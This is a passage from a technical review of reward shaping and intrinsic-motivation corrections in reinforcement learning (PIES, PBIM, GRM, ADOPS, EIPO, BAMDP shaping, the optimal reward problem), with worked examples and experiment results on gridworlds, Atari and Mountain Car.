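Because the converted reward equals the advice on average, which is the conversion's main appeal, an agent that skips the correction optimizes the task reward plus the raw advice. In the two-state example, let the advice be 0.5 for stepping from A to B, and consider an agent that currently finishes at B. One more lap before finishing is worth 0.81 on the task, and the learned potential for turning back is −0.45. The shaped value of turning back is 0.81 + 0.45 = 1.26, while finishing at once is worth 1, so the agent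 turns back, just as it would under the plain bonus.

The original tests did not reveal this because they used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid in which the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the original method did not converge to the optimal route, even when the initial rate of random actions rose from 10% to 50%. Adding back Φₜ fixed this, but agents with helpful advice then learned more slowly than agents with none. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice keeps lowering Φ. The potential the agent adds back is then more negative than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, and the difference counts against the recommended action.

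### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own proposal, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only and learns Φ from the negated advice as before, so −Φ estimates how much advice reward will follow an action. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent learns without shaping, so the method needs no conditions on the advice or the environment.

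Despite its name, PIES offers recovery only in the limit. In the two-state example, an agent with accurate values still turns back at B while the weight ξ is above 0.42, and finishes only once ξ has dropped below that. C determines how long this detour lasts in training. In the small grid, the best setting was C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice. PIES found the optimal route in both cases, and it sped up learning in the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task, where the advice was good. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned C separately for each kind of advice. A designer who cannot tell good advice from bad must pick one value and accept either a longer distortion or less help.

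### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, keep the bonus throughout training but cancel it within each episode. Their basic method, PBIM, pays the agent its usual bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂, … until the last of the episode's N steps. On that step, the agent instead receives

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

At the end of the episode, the method subtracts every bonus it has given, dividing each by a power of γ to offset the discounting in between. In the two-state example with a bonus of 0.5 for each step from A to B, an agent that finishes at once receives 0.5 and then −0.5/0.9 = −0.56, for a discounted total of 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.56 = 0. An agent that makes one extra lap receives the bonus twice and loses 1.24 at the end, so its discounted total is also zero.

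The shaping preserves the optimal policy because it shifts the value of every action at step t by the same amount. The final repayment cancels all the bonuses the agent collects from step t onward. It also includes the bonuses from before step t, which the agent's current choice cannot change.

This last step assumes that the bonus at time t does not depend on actions the agent takes after t, a condition Forbes and colleagues call "future-agnostic". Otherwise, a current action could change an earlier bonus. Visit counts, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND all meet the condition. The main exception Forbes and colleagues name is empowerment, which values a state partly by the agent's later actions.

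The correction also requires the episode to end. An agent that moves between A and B forever never reaches a last step, so it keeps the full 2.63 from the plain bonus. With a time limit, the correction subtracts that bonus at the last step, and looping loses its advantage.

The repayment need not wait until the end. In generalized reward matching, or GRM, the designer chooses a matching function m(t, i), the share of the bonus from step i that the method takes back at step t:

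F'ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ / γᵗ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t. The shares of each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no repayment may come before the bonus itself. In the simplest family, the agent repays each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 the repayment cancels the bonus at once and nothing is left. With D = 1 the agent earns the latest bonus minus the previous one divided by γ, which is ordinary potential-based shaping with the last bonus received, divided by γ, as the potential. PBIM is the case in which D is at least as long as the episode.

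Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies can be written as a GRM reward. Choosing among such rewards therefore means choosing how long the agent can act on a bonus before it learns that the bonus adds nothing in total. Laud and DeJong's work on the reward horizon favours prompt feedback, whereas GRM gives the bonus promptly but deliberately delays cancelling it, so that the agent has time to follow it.

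If the bonuses are always positive and are subtracted only at the end of an episode, the only negative reward comes on the last step, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where episodes end. In an exploration task, these are often the places it needs to reach. The normalised version of each method subtracts the average bonus from every bonus, so that neither the bonuses nor the final correction is systematically positive or negative.

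### Where repayment works

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in an 8 by 8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps for a reward of 1. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to the current cell in the episode, counted separately with and without the key. This bonus encourages the agent to delay reaching the goal. Waiting one step lowers the goal's discounted value by at most 0.005 when γ = 0.995, and the bonus for that step is larger than this when α = 0.025 and the cell has had fewer than four visits so far.

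| Reward, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995 | Training steps to convergence | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | did not converge | 634.7 |
| GRM with D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
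| GRM with D = 1, not normalised | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

With the plain bonus, agents could learn the task but kept wasting steps. Repaying the bonus after ten steps removed most of the waste and cut training to about a fifth. Whether agents learned at all with PBIM depended on normalisation. The advantage shrank when the bonus distorted the task less. With γ = 0.99, the plain bonus converged faster than PBIM, probably because the agent learned to ignore the repaid bonus before it had solved the task. Each row seems to come from one training run spread over 16 parallel environments, so small differences between rows mean little.

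The second test was a short walk along a cliff edge, a task that needs no bonus. Q-learning without a bonus found the 13-step route in about 500 episodes. With a strong RND bonus, it took around 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, and the normalised corrections avoided most of this delay. Even so, over ten training runs, only the agents without a bonus and those with D = 1 reached the best return every time. Some agents whose correction provably preserves the optimal policy were still taking detours after 5,000 episodes.

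### The debt that explodes

The interest on a late repayment grows exponentially. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, bonuses with a discounted total of 1 lead to a final penalty of

1 / 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 23,000

In theory this does no harm, because discounting back to the first step shrinks the penalty back to 1. But a neural network has to learn from the penalty at its full size, alongside bonuses perhaps a million times smaller. In the key-and-door task, the longest possible episode multiplied the total by about 25 at γ = 0.995 and about 600 at γ = 0.99. An episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last 4,500 steps, which at γ = 0.99 gives a factor of more than 10¹⁹.

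Subtracting the bonus early keeps the correction from exploding. After ten steps, the amount subtracted is only about 10% larger than the original bonus. But in a game where the next reward may be hundreds of steps away, a bonus that is subtracted within ten steps gives the agent little reason to keep going. Within this family, the designer has to trade numerical stability against how long the bonus encourages the agent.

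### Correcting only the harmful part

All potential-based corrections make the total shaping reward independent of the agent's actions, which is sufficient but not necessary to preserve the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample in which the shaping reward equals the task reward, so every reward doubles. The optimal policies stay the same, but in any task where actions affect the return, they also affect the shaping return, so no potential can express it. Converting this shaping reward with GRM would discard its useful signal.

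Their method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only where it would alter the ranking of actions. Like RND, it uses separate value estimates for the task reward (marked E) and the bonus (marked I). Let Δ be the amount by which an action's combined value falls short of the current policy's:

Δ = [V_E(s) + V_I(s)] − [Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s')]

ADOPS adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F:

F₂ = min(0, Δ − ε) if Q_E(s, a) < V_E(s)

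F₂ = max(0, Δ) if Q_E(s, a) ≥ V_E(s)

where ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is worse than the current policy on the task but the bonus makes it look as good or better, the correction lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse. If an action is at least as good on the task but the bonus makes it look worse, the correction raises the bonus until the two are level. Otherwise F₂ is zero.

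In the two-state example, an agent that finishes at B earns 1. Turning back for another lap is worth 0.81 on the task alone, but 1.26 with the bonus. So Δ is −0.26, and the correction subtracts just over 0.26. The step from A to B keeps its full bonus of 0.5 because that bonus does not change any decision at A. Unlike PBIM, the method does not require episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on future actions.

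The proof needs a different assumption, about the learning algorithm. Suppose the agent already loops forever, so that its combined value at B is 2.37 and its task value is 0. Finishing has a task value of 1, so the correction raises its combined value by 1.37, to 2.37. Finishing and looping are then tied, and the reward gives the agent no reason to leave the loop. But if the agent finishes, even only some of the time, looping has a strictly lower value than finishing. Forbes, Wang and colleagues call a policy like the endless loop unstable, meaning that changing one action in one state gives a policy that is no worse when evaluated under the old policy and strictly better when evaluated under the new one. They assume that training never settles on an unstable policy.

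This is plausible for an agent that keeps trying other actions, but it makes the guarantee a different kind from Ng and colleagues' theorem, which concerns only the reward. The ADOPS reward changes whenever the policy does, so there is no single shaped problem whose optimum can be compared with the original's. Bahrpeyma makes a related point about potentials that depend on a learner's own value estimates. A result about the combined system of learner and environment does not imply that the original task's optimal policies remain optimal.

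### How accurate the values have to be

The ADOPS proof assumes exact values. Forbes, Wang and colleagues extend it to estimated values by arguing that, if the errors are bounded, the learner does no worse in the worst case than it would without the bonus. This is a weak assurance in a game with sparse rewards, because a learner without the bonus may never score.

The agent also needs accurate values for places it has not been. Suppose it knows a reward worth 1, and an unexplored corridor leads to a reward worth 10. Its task estimate for the corridor is 0, so ADOPS treats entering it as a mistake. However large the novelty bonus, the correction cuts it until the corridor looks slightly worse than staying with the known reward. The agent is nearly indifferent and may still enter by chance, but the bonus no longer draws it there. Exact values would fix this, because the agent would know that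 the corridor's last step is worth 10 and could work back from there, but the bonus is meant to help the agent collect that very information.

A variant called ADOPES deals with this by multiplying F₂ by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The agent explores with the unmodified bonus while its value estimates are poor, and the correction takes full effect once they have improved. PIES also starts with the full bonus but ends with none, whereas an ADOPES agent still receives whatever part of the bonus does not change the ranking.

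### The corrections on *Montezuma's Revenge*

In their 2025 paper, Forbes and colleagues compared all these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge* by adding each correction to the same RND agent. They didn't clip the game's rewards, because clipping would treat rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 as equal, which could itself change the best policy. They also adapted PIES to fade out the RND bonus itself instead of a separate advice term used to choose actions.

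| Method | Training runs | Final score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | never scored |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 10 | lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM with D = 1, not normalised | 10 | lower, p = 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, not significant |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher, p = 0.038 |
| ADOPES, starting with half the bonus | 20 | higher, not significant |

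PBIM failed almost immediately. Forbes and colleagues observed final penalties of around 10¹⁹, consistent with the arithmetic, and the agents chose to stand still with a probability close to 1. Each version was run only once, which is little evidence in general, but the observed penalties leave little doubt about the cause. In a preliminary search over delays, shorter delays did consistently better, but even the best delay, a single step, did worse than leaving the bonus uncorrected.

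PIES did well at first, but its scores fell rapidly as its bonus neared zero, halfway through training, and never recovered. Its early success may have had little to do with the guarantee. RND's default bonus weight was untuned and probably too high, so any method that lowered it would have helped for a while. The ADOPES agents that started with half the bonus also learned faster than the others, which supports this explanation.

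All three ADOPS variants beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that they beat plain RND is much weaker. Only ADOPES beat it significantly, and with three variants tested, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. A better-tuned RND bonus might also have narrowed the gap. The experiment shows that a correction can work without severely impairing exploration in a hard game, which the earlier methods had not managed, but it covers only one game. It also does not establish that the ADOPES agents ended up near the optimal policy, since nobody checked their value estimates against the true values.

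### Tuning the bonus against the task reward

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, leave the bonus unchanged and adjust its weight. Their method, EIPO, starts from the constraint that a policy must earn the maximum possible task reward, and looks for the highest combined reward among the policies that satisfy it. Such a policy would be optimal for the task by definition, so the bonus could only break ties among optimal policies.

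The maximum task reward is unknown, so EIPO trains two policies. One maximises the task reward alone, and the other maximises

(1 + α)R + F

where α is a weight of at least zero. When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. When the mixed policy earns more, α falls. In the two-state example with a bonus of 0.5, the mixed policy loops as long as α is below 1.37 and earns no task reward, while the task-only policy earns 0.9. The difference keeps pushing α up until finishing becomes the better choice.

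Training alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy collects experience and the task-only policy learns from it, and in the other they swap roles. The task-only policy can therefore use discoveries made with the bonus. Reusing data this way relies on the two policies staying similar, so the algorithm limits how much they can diverge in each update.

EIPO has no guarantee for the final policy. The constraint compares the mixed policy with the best task-only policy found so far, so if both miss the same distant reward, the constraint appears satisfied. ADOPS has a similar weakness because it also evaluates the bonus using what the agent has learned about the task so far. But EIPO can lower α again when the bonus helps, whereas ADOPS always cuts a bonus that favours an apparently worse action.

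Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a steady reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots were placed at random in each episode. Because the dots kept moving, RND never stopped rewarding the agent for looking at them, and RND agents did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO did better than both over five runs. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off when the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

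They then tested the methods on 61 Atari games, training each method with PPO at least five times per game. They report the probability of improvement, roughly the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. Against the task reward alone, this probability was 0.49 for RND, which agrees with Taïga and colleagues' results, and 0.65 for EIPO, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.67.

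EIPO's gain does not seem to come only from training a pair of policies or from fading the bonus over time. A method that also keeps two policies close together but has no constraint did no better than RND with normalised task rewards. EIPO also beat an RND bonus that faded on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose over time, as it would under a fading schedule, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, a late drop in α coincided with a jump in the score. EIPO also did better than RND on a smaller set of games where Chen and colleagues tuned RND's bonus weight for each game. The best weights were hard to predict. In *James Bond*, a large bonus worked better than a small one, even though the game counts as easy to explore.

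On the games where RND beats the task reward alone, which are presumably the ones that are hard to explore, EIPO and RND with normalised task rewards scored too similarly to tell which was better. Their mean scores were 436 and 427 on a scale relative to PPO, with confidence intervals from about 100 to more than 850. EIPO's advantage therefore comes mostly from avoiding harm on games that need little exploration.

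All 61 games used the same initial α, so the designers did not have to tune it for each one. When Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and kept the same settings, the gains became less consistent. The module's bonus may be less useful, or α's starting value and step size may need retuning for each kind of bonus. Chen and colleagues also suggest applying the method to ordinary shaping rewards, since the constraint does not require the extra reward to be intrinsic.

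## Potentials over what the agent knows

A potential that depends only on the ordinary state cannot reflect what the agent knows, so *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell) makes the agent's knowledge part of the state. A bonus for novelty or learning can then be a potential difference, and much of the original theory still applies.

### The caterpillar and the bush

Their framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The agent doesn't know which MDP it is in, but it has a prior probability for each possible MDP. A state of the BAMDP is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the ordinary state and h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far. A policy for a BAMDP chooses an action for every possible history, so it amounts to a complete learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest expected return over the agent's whole life, including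 the time spent learning.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each bite gives a reward of 21. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush costs 5. With probability 10% the bush has food worth 150 per bite, and otherwise it has none. The caterpillar can find out only by taking a bite there. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. A caterpillar that tries the bush can stay if it finds food and go back for good if it doesn't, so its expected return on arrival is

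0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (−5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) = 637

From the weed, this is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore explores, even though it finds nothing nine times out of ten.

Many common learning algorithms would leave the caterpillar on the weed. Lidayan and colleagues model these algorithms as certainty-equivalent, which means the algorithms pick the policy with the best average return under current beliefs and assume they will follow it forever. This assumption leaves out the option of turning back, so they value moving to the bush at only −5 + 0.95 × 15/0.05 = 280. The caterpillar makes this mistake even if its beliefs are correct.

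The mistake is small at each step. One more bite of the weed followed by exploration is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, only 9 less than leaving at once. If the agent repeats the mistake forever, the discounted losses add up to 9/0.05 = 180, the whole difference between 600 and 420. The paper proves that, in general, an algorithm's expected shortfall is the discounted sum of such gaps along its path. A bonus helps if it steers the agent towards actions with smaller gaps.

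### Two kinds of value

To describe what a bonus should reward, the paper splits the optimal value of a BAMDP state in two. The value of opportunity is what the ordinary state would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs, written h₀. The value of information is the difference that the history makes:

V_O = V*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

V_I = V*(⟨s, h⟩) − V*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

They add up to V*(⟨s, h⟩) because V*(⟨s, h₀⟩) cancels. For the caterpillar, the values are:

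| Position and knowledge | Opportunity | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed, bush untested | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Weed, bush known to be empty | 600 | −180 | 420 |
| Bush, untested | 637 | 0 | 637 |
| Bush, food found | 637 | 2,363 | 3,000 |

By this definition, bad news has negative value, but knowledge has positive value on average. A caterpillar on the weed that already knew the truth about the bush could expect 0.1 × 2,845 + 0.9 × 420 = 663, which is 63 more than without that knowledge. A count bonus is the same whether the news is good or bad, so at best it reflects this average.

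Most bonuses correct an agent's estimate of one component or the other, and they fail when they track that component badly:

| Bonus | What it corrects | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, counts, information gain | Too little value on information | The information is noise or has no use in the task |
| Entropy of the agent's actions | Too little value on trying other actions | Behaviour becomes too random to reach anywhere new |
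| Closeness to a goal, points scored | Too little value on promising states | Points do not track success |
| Surprise minimisation, penalties for overextended joints | Too much value on risky states | The unpredictable or penalised states are safe |

The paper's example for surprise minimisation is a driverless taxi. Avoiding unpredictable traffic is sensible, but if the changing advertisements in Times Square also count as surprising, the taxi will take needless detours around a safe destination. The designer should penalise only surprise about things that can cause accidents, such as the positions of other vehicles.

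Empowerment corrects both estimates because it is the entropy difference H(a | s) − H(a | s, s'). The first term rewards a wide range of actions, and the second penalises states where the agent's action can no longer be inferred from the outcome, as when a predator has caught it. This explains why empowered agents in earlier work hid from predators in a tiny corner, although researchers had usually described such agents as seeking positions of maximum influence.

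This scheme explains failures better than it predicts them, because the value of information depends on a prior over tasks that designers can rarely write down. A bonus can also steer an agent away from information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, an agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display. Or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Inspection is strictly more informative, because the agent could generate such digits itself. Yet the policies that maximise surprise and those that maximise empowerment skip inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Policies that maximise a count bonus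 skip it when the planning horizon is at least 64 steps. These policies are exactly optimal for their bonuses, so more training would not help.

Viteri and colleagues also show that the undiscounted total of information gain is always higher for a strictly more informative policy, if the number of possible worlds is finite. The expected gains add up to the fall in uncertainty from start to finish, whatever path the agent takes. This is the telescoping sum again, with certainty as the potential and γ = 1. The total still measures how much the agent learns, not how useful it is, so learning the colour of the bush would count as much as learning something equally uncertain about its food.

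### A potential that survives leaving the room

Lidayan and colleagues' shaping rewards have the familiar form, with the history in place of the state:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Let φ be the number of different rooms that the charging robot has visited. Unlike a potential over states, φ doesn't fall when the robot leaves a room. With γ = 0.9, a robot that has seen three rooms receives 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 for entering a fourth, and 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 for a step that discovers nothing. Entering the new room therefore earns it 0.9 more on that step. But afterwards the penalty for each step without a discovery is 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the robot runs forever, the extra 0.1 on every later step adds up to 0.9 after discounting, which cancels the reward for discovering the room.

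The first theorem concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer learner adjusts an inner learning algorithm until it performs well across many tasks drawn from the prior. F has the form above if and only if the best algorithm under shaping is also Bayes-optimal without shaping in every such problem. This form is sufficient because the shaping rewards over a lifetime add up to −φ(h₀), whichever algorithm the outer learner tries. It is necessary because, for any other F, the construction described earlier makes the worse of two actions look better.

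The proof is harder than the original because the history here includes rewards, and adding F to them could change what the agent appears to know. In the theorem, therefore, only the outer learner receives the shaping rewards, and the inner algorithm's history excludes them. Leaving them out loses no information about the task, because the designer fixes F in advance.

As with the original theorem, near-optimal solutions stay near-optimal. If an algorithm is optimal only over the next k steps, its expected loss is at most

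2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ))

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the task reward. With γ = 0.95, a potential of at most 10 and rewards of at most 1, this is 0.34 for k = 100 and 0.002 for k = 200.

Potential-based shaping preserves the Bayes-optimal algorithm, which may not follow the best policy for the MDP the agent is actually in. At γ = 0.8, staying on the weed is worth 105 and exploring is worth only 100.5, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never tries the bush, with or without the shaping, even in MDPs where the bush is full of food.

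### The guarantee for ordinary training

Most designers train one agent on one task and judge the policy it learns by its return in an episode. If an episode starts at history hₜ and lasts N steps, its shaping rewards add up to

γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ)

where n = N. The first term depends on the policy, since a policy that finds a new room ends the episode with a higher φ. Exact policy invariance is therefore lost.

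The second theorem gives a weaker guarantee. If φ is bounded and never falls during training, then for every ε > 0 there is a training step after which any policy that the algorithm produces and that maximises the shaped return is within ε of optimal on the task. The proof uses the fact that a bounded quantity that never falls must level off, so eventually φ has less than ε left to rise. From then on, the bonus can give the agent's policy an advantage of less than ε, and it cannot put any other policy at a disadvantage, because no policy can lower φ.

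The theorem puts no limit on how long "eventually" takes. The robot might enter the last room in its tenth episode or its millionth, and until then the bonus can justify a detour. But the inequality in the proof also limits the total task return lost. In each episode, a policy that maximises the shaped return gives up no more task return than the amount by which it is expected to raise φ. Over the whole of training, these losses cannot exceed the range of φ. If φ can rise only from 0 to 5, an ideal agent loses at most 5 in task return to exploration, though it may do so at any time. Strehl and Littman's bound on exploratory mistakes likewise limits their total but not their timing. Both the theorem and this limit assume that the agent finds the policy with the highest shaped return.

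Bahrpeyma accordingly puts the two theorems in different classes, the first as exact preservation and the second as eventual approximate optimality.

The second proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. With φ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is 3.66 after 100 steps and 1.34 after 200, so an agent could gain 2.3 by ending the episode early. The fix is to add, on the final step, the shaping rewards that would have followed if the history had stayed frozen until the full length, which makes the leftover term 1.34 in both episodes. Forbes and colleagues' PBIM instead cancels all bonuses at the end of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues consider this unsuitable for information, since what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

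The paper names counts and information gain as natural examples of bounded, rising potentials, but neither always qualifies. The number of different states visited does if there are finitely many states, but a running total of the usual 1/√n bonuses grows without limit, roughly as 2√n. An informative clue can also reduce certainty, as when it raises the caterpillar's belief that there is food from 10% to 50%. A designer can keep the potential from falling by using the highest certainty reached so far.

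### Bandits, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues tested the first theorem on two-armed slot machines. One arm paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, with the better arm chosen at random. The agent had ten pulls before it faced a new machine. It was a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier pulls, and an outer algorithm, A2C, trained it to earn more over the ten pulls. Without shaping, the agent tried both arms too often early in training, and A2C corrected this only gradually.

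The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. It dropped to zero after the tenth pull, when knowledge of the machine is no longer useful. Averaged over ten training runs, A2C found good agents sooner with this potential and still converged to the optimal strategy. When A2C received the same count as a direct bonus, it settled on agents that kept pulling the arm that paid out first. This strategy does badly when the worse arm pays out first. After that arm fails once, the two arms are equally likely to be the better one, and after it fails again, the other arm is 90% likely to be better, but the bonus keeps the agent from switching. The direct bonus was also large, since the count can reach ten while a pull pays at most 1, so a smaller bonus might have done less damage.

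The second experiment had a single state and 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The learner was DQN, with an exploration rate that fell from 100% to 5% over the first 120 steps. Agents whose potential was the number of different levers tried so far tried more levers than agents without a bonus, and still converged on pulling the right one every time. Agents given a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls kept alternating between the right lever and others. With natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in a row gives a bonus of about 23 per pull, more than twice the reward from the right lever. A bonus a quarter of that size would have left the right lever optimal. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the potential did not need its size tuned in this way, and the evidence for that is fairly solid, with 32 runs per condition.

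The researchers tested three forms of the same idea on Mountain Car, the most realistic of the three tasks, and trained PPO ten times with each. An episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps, with the usual reward of −1 per step. The car's distance from the bottom of its valley is an obvious measure of progress.

When the car's distance from the bottom was added directly to the reward with a weight of 4, the car climbed further early in training but later learned to avoid the goal. At that weight, the bonus exceeds the step penalty whenever the car is more than 0.25 from the bottom, so a long episode yields more reward than one that ends at the goal.

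Using the distance as a potential over states was safe but did not help. The paper's suggested explanation is that the car has to roll back down to gain momentum, and loses the reward it has just earned each time. The constant in the potential may also have contributed, since it mattered in Müller and Kudenko's tests on this task and this experiment did not vary it.

The third form used the greatest distance reached so far in training, which never falls and is bounded by the width of the valley. The car could therefore roll back without losing the reward it had gained. Because the car sometimes sets a record by luck, the potential moved only halfway towards a new record on each step, which left some reward for reaching the same point again. With this potential, PPO reached the goal sooner than without shaping and did not learn to avoid the goal.

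### Rewriting curiosity

Prediction error rises and falls, so it doesn't meet the second theorem's condition. Using the current error as a potential would be safe in meta-learning, but in ordinary training an agent could finish every episode in front of the noisy television and keep the high potential. Lidayan and colleagues instead split curiosity into two parts and give each its own potential.

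One part is the attraction of unfamiliar states. Its potential is the error of a frozen predictor on the current state, much like random network distillation with training paused. Because the predictor doesn't change within an episode, this potential depends only on the state, and the original theorem applies. The other part is the value of improving the agent's model of the environment. Its potential is the best accuracy the model has reached on a fixed set of recorded transitions, smoothed like the car's record. Watching a random television cannot keep raising this accuracy, even if some of the recorded transitions come from the television.

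The frozen parts become outdated as the agent learns. The designer can update them between batches of training, but must keep the set of transitions fixed long enough for the accuracy to level off. Each update also restarts the wait for any guarantee that holds only eventually.

The experiment used a row of eight states, with the only reward at the far end, seven moves from the start. Each episode lasted eight steps. In two states near the start, an action called "watch TV" moved the agent randomly between them. A Q-learning agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus reliably ended up watching TV and earned almost no task reward once the bonus's weight was high enough. With the rewritten bonus, the agent found the reward faster than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it. Each of the two potentials also worked alone.

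The test is better evidence of safety than of usefulness. Instead of training the frozen predictor, the researchers set its error to 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four, so the potential rose towards the only reward. Errors that peaked elsewhere would have been equally safe but might have slowed the agent down.

### Conversion by hand

Designing such potentials is a manual process, as the paper acknowledges. The designer has to find a quantity that reflects useful knowledge, bound it, keep it from falling and decide what to freeze. By comparison, Forbes and colleagues present ADOPS as a plug-and-play correction for any bonus, though it needs good value estimates. A count of levers or a record height is easy to find in a small task. In a large video game, the number of different screens has no useful bound, and to count rooms the designer must know what counts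 as a room. None of the experiments approached that scale, and Bahrpeyma's 2026 review does not independently confirm either guarantee for deep reinforcement learning.

Designers can instead leave the bonus unconverted and make sure that it fades. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also include the agent's beliefs in the state, but they use information gain directly as the bonus. They prove that this bonus converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment. This gives designers less to build, but the bonus can distort behaviour until then.

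Potentials over beliefs also appear in work on reward machines, which are diagrams that track an agent's progress through the stages of a task. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the agent's sensors are unreliable, so it holds a probability for each stage, and the potential is the average of the stages' values weighted by these probabilities. This rewards the agent for making progress, but not for learning which stage it is in. If an agent is 50% sure that it has completed a stage worth 1, its potential is 0.5. Checking will move this to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so before discounting the agent gains no shaping reward on average from checking.

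Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, applied a related reward to language models playing 20 Questions. After each answer, they measured the probability b that the model gave to the secret word, and added the bonus

F = λ max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

Without the maximum, this would be a potential difference over histories with γ = 1. The maximum means that the model earns reward whenever b rises and loses nothing when it falls, as in the bicycle experiment. If b drops from 2% to 1% and then returns to 2%, the model earns 0.69λ. The limit of 20 questions and a penalty for extra turns restrict how often this can happen.

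With the clipped bonus, a model with 4 billion parameters guessed 33.7% of unseen words, compared with 24.4% for one trained with a standard method that rewards only whole games. Auzina and colleagues also tried the unclipped difference, which trained noticeably worse because large, often negative, changes outweighed the reward for winning. The unclipped version would not have had the guarantee either, because their algorithm credits each question with its own bonus and the final result, but not the bonuses that follow. Setting the weight λ to 0.1 gave the best results, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

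## When the best reward differs from the task reward

Potential-based shaping and the corrections built on it preserve the task's optimal policy, which matters most to an agent that can find that policy. Many agents can't, because they plan only a few steps ahead, rely on a crude model of their environment or stop learning too soon. The designer of such a bounded agent might do better to choose the reward that leads the agent to earn the most task reward, even if an ideal agent would respond to the chosen reward differently.

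### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this question into an optimisation problem. Let A(R') be an agent that learns or plans with the reward R', and let h be the history of everything it does in its environment. U(h) is the total task reward in that history, including whatever the agent loses while it is still learning. The optimal reward is

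R* = arg max E[U(h) | h comes from A(R')]

where the maximum is over a set of candidate rewards R'. In terms of shaping, the designer adds F = R* − R to the task reward R. If R is itself a candidate, the agent earns at least as much with R* as with R, because otherwise the search would have returned R. This guarantee compares the agent only with itself under another reward. It does not put the agent near the optimal policy.

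Designers care about the task reward that their agent actually earns. An agent with unlimited abilities would earn the most by pursuing R. Real agents are bounded, so one that pursues R may fall well short of that maximum and may get closer by pursuing a different reward. The charging robot, for example, would earn more task reward if a penalty kept it out of the narrow passage where it gets stuck. A good shaping reward therefore need not preserve the optimal policy, and a shaping reward that does preserve it can still be a bad one. Devlin and Kudenko trained agents with random potentials, which preserve the optimal policy, but these agents learned more slowly than unshaped ones and so would have earned less task reward if training had stopped early.

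The argument's weak point is the claim that a bounded agent may do better with a reward other than the task reward. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, concedes that this isn't obvious, since an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will usually be bad at maximising others too. Whether a better reward exists depends on the agent and the task, so the claim needs to be tested in experiments.

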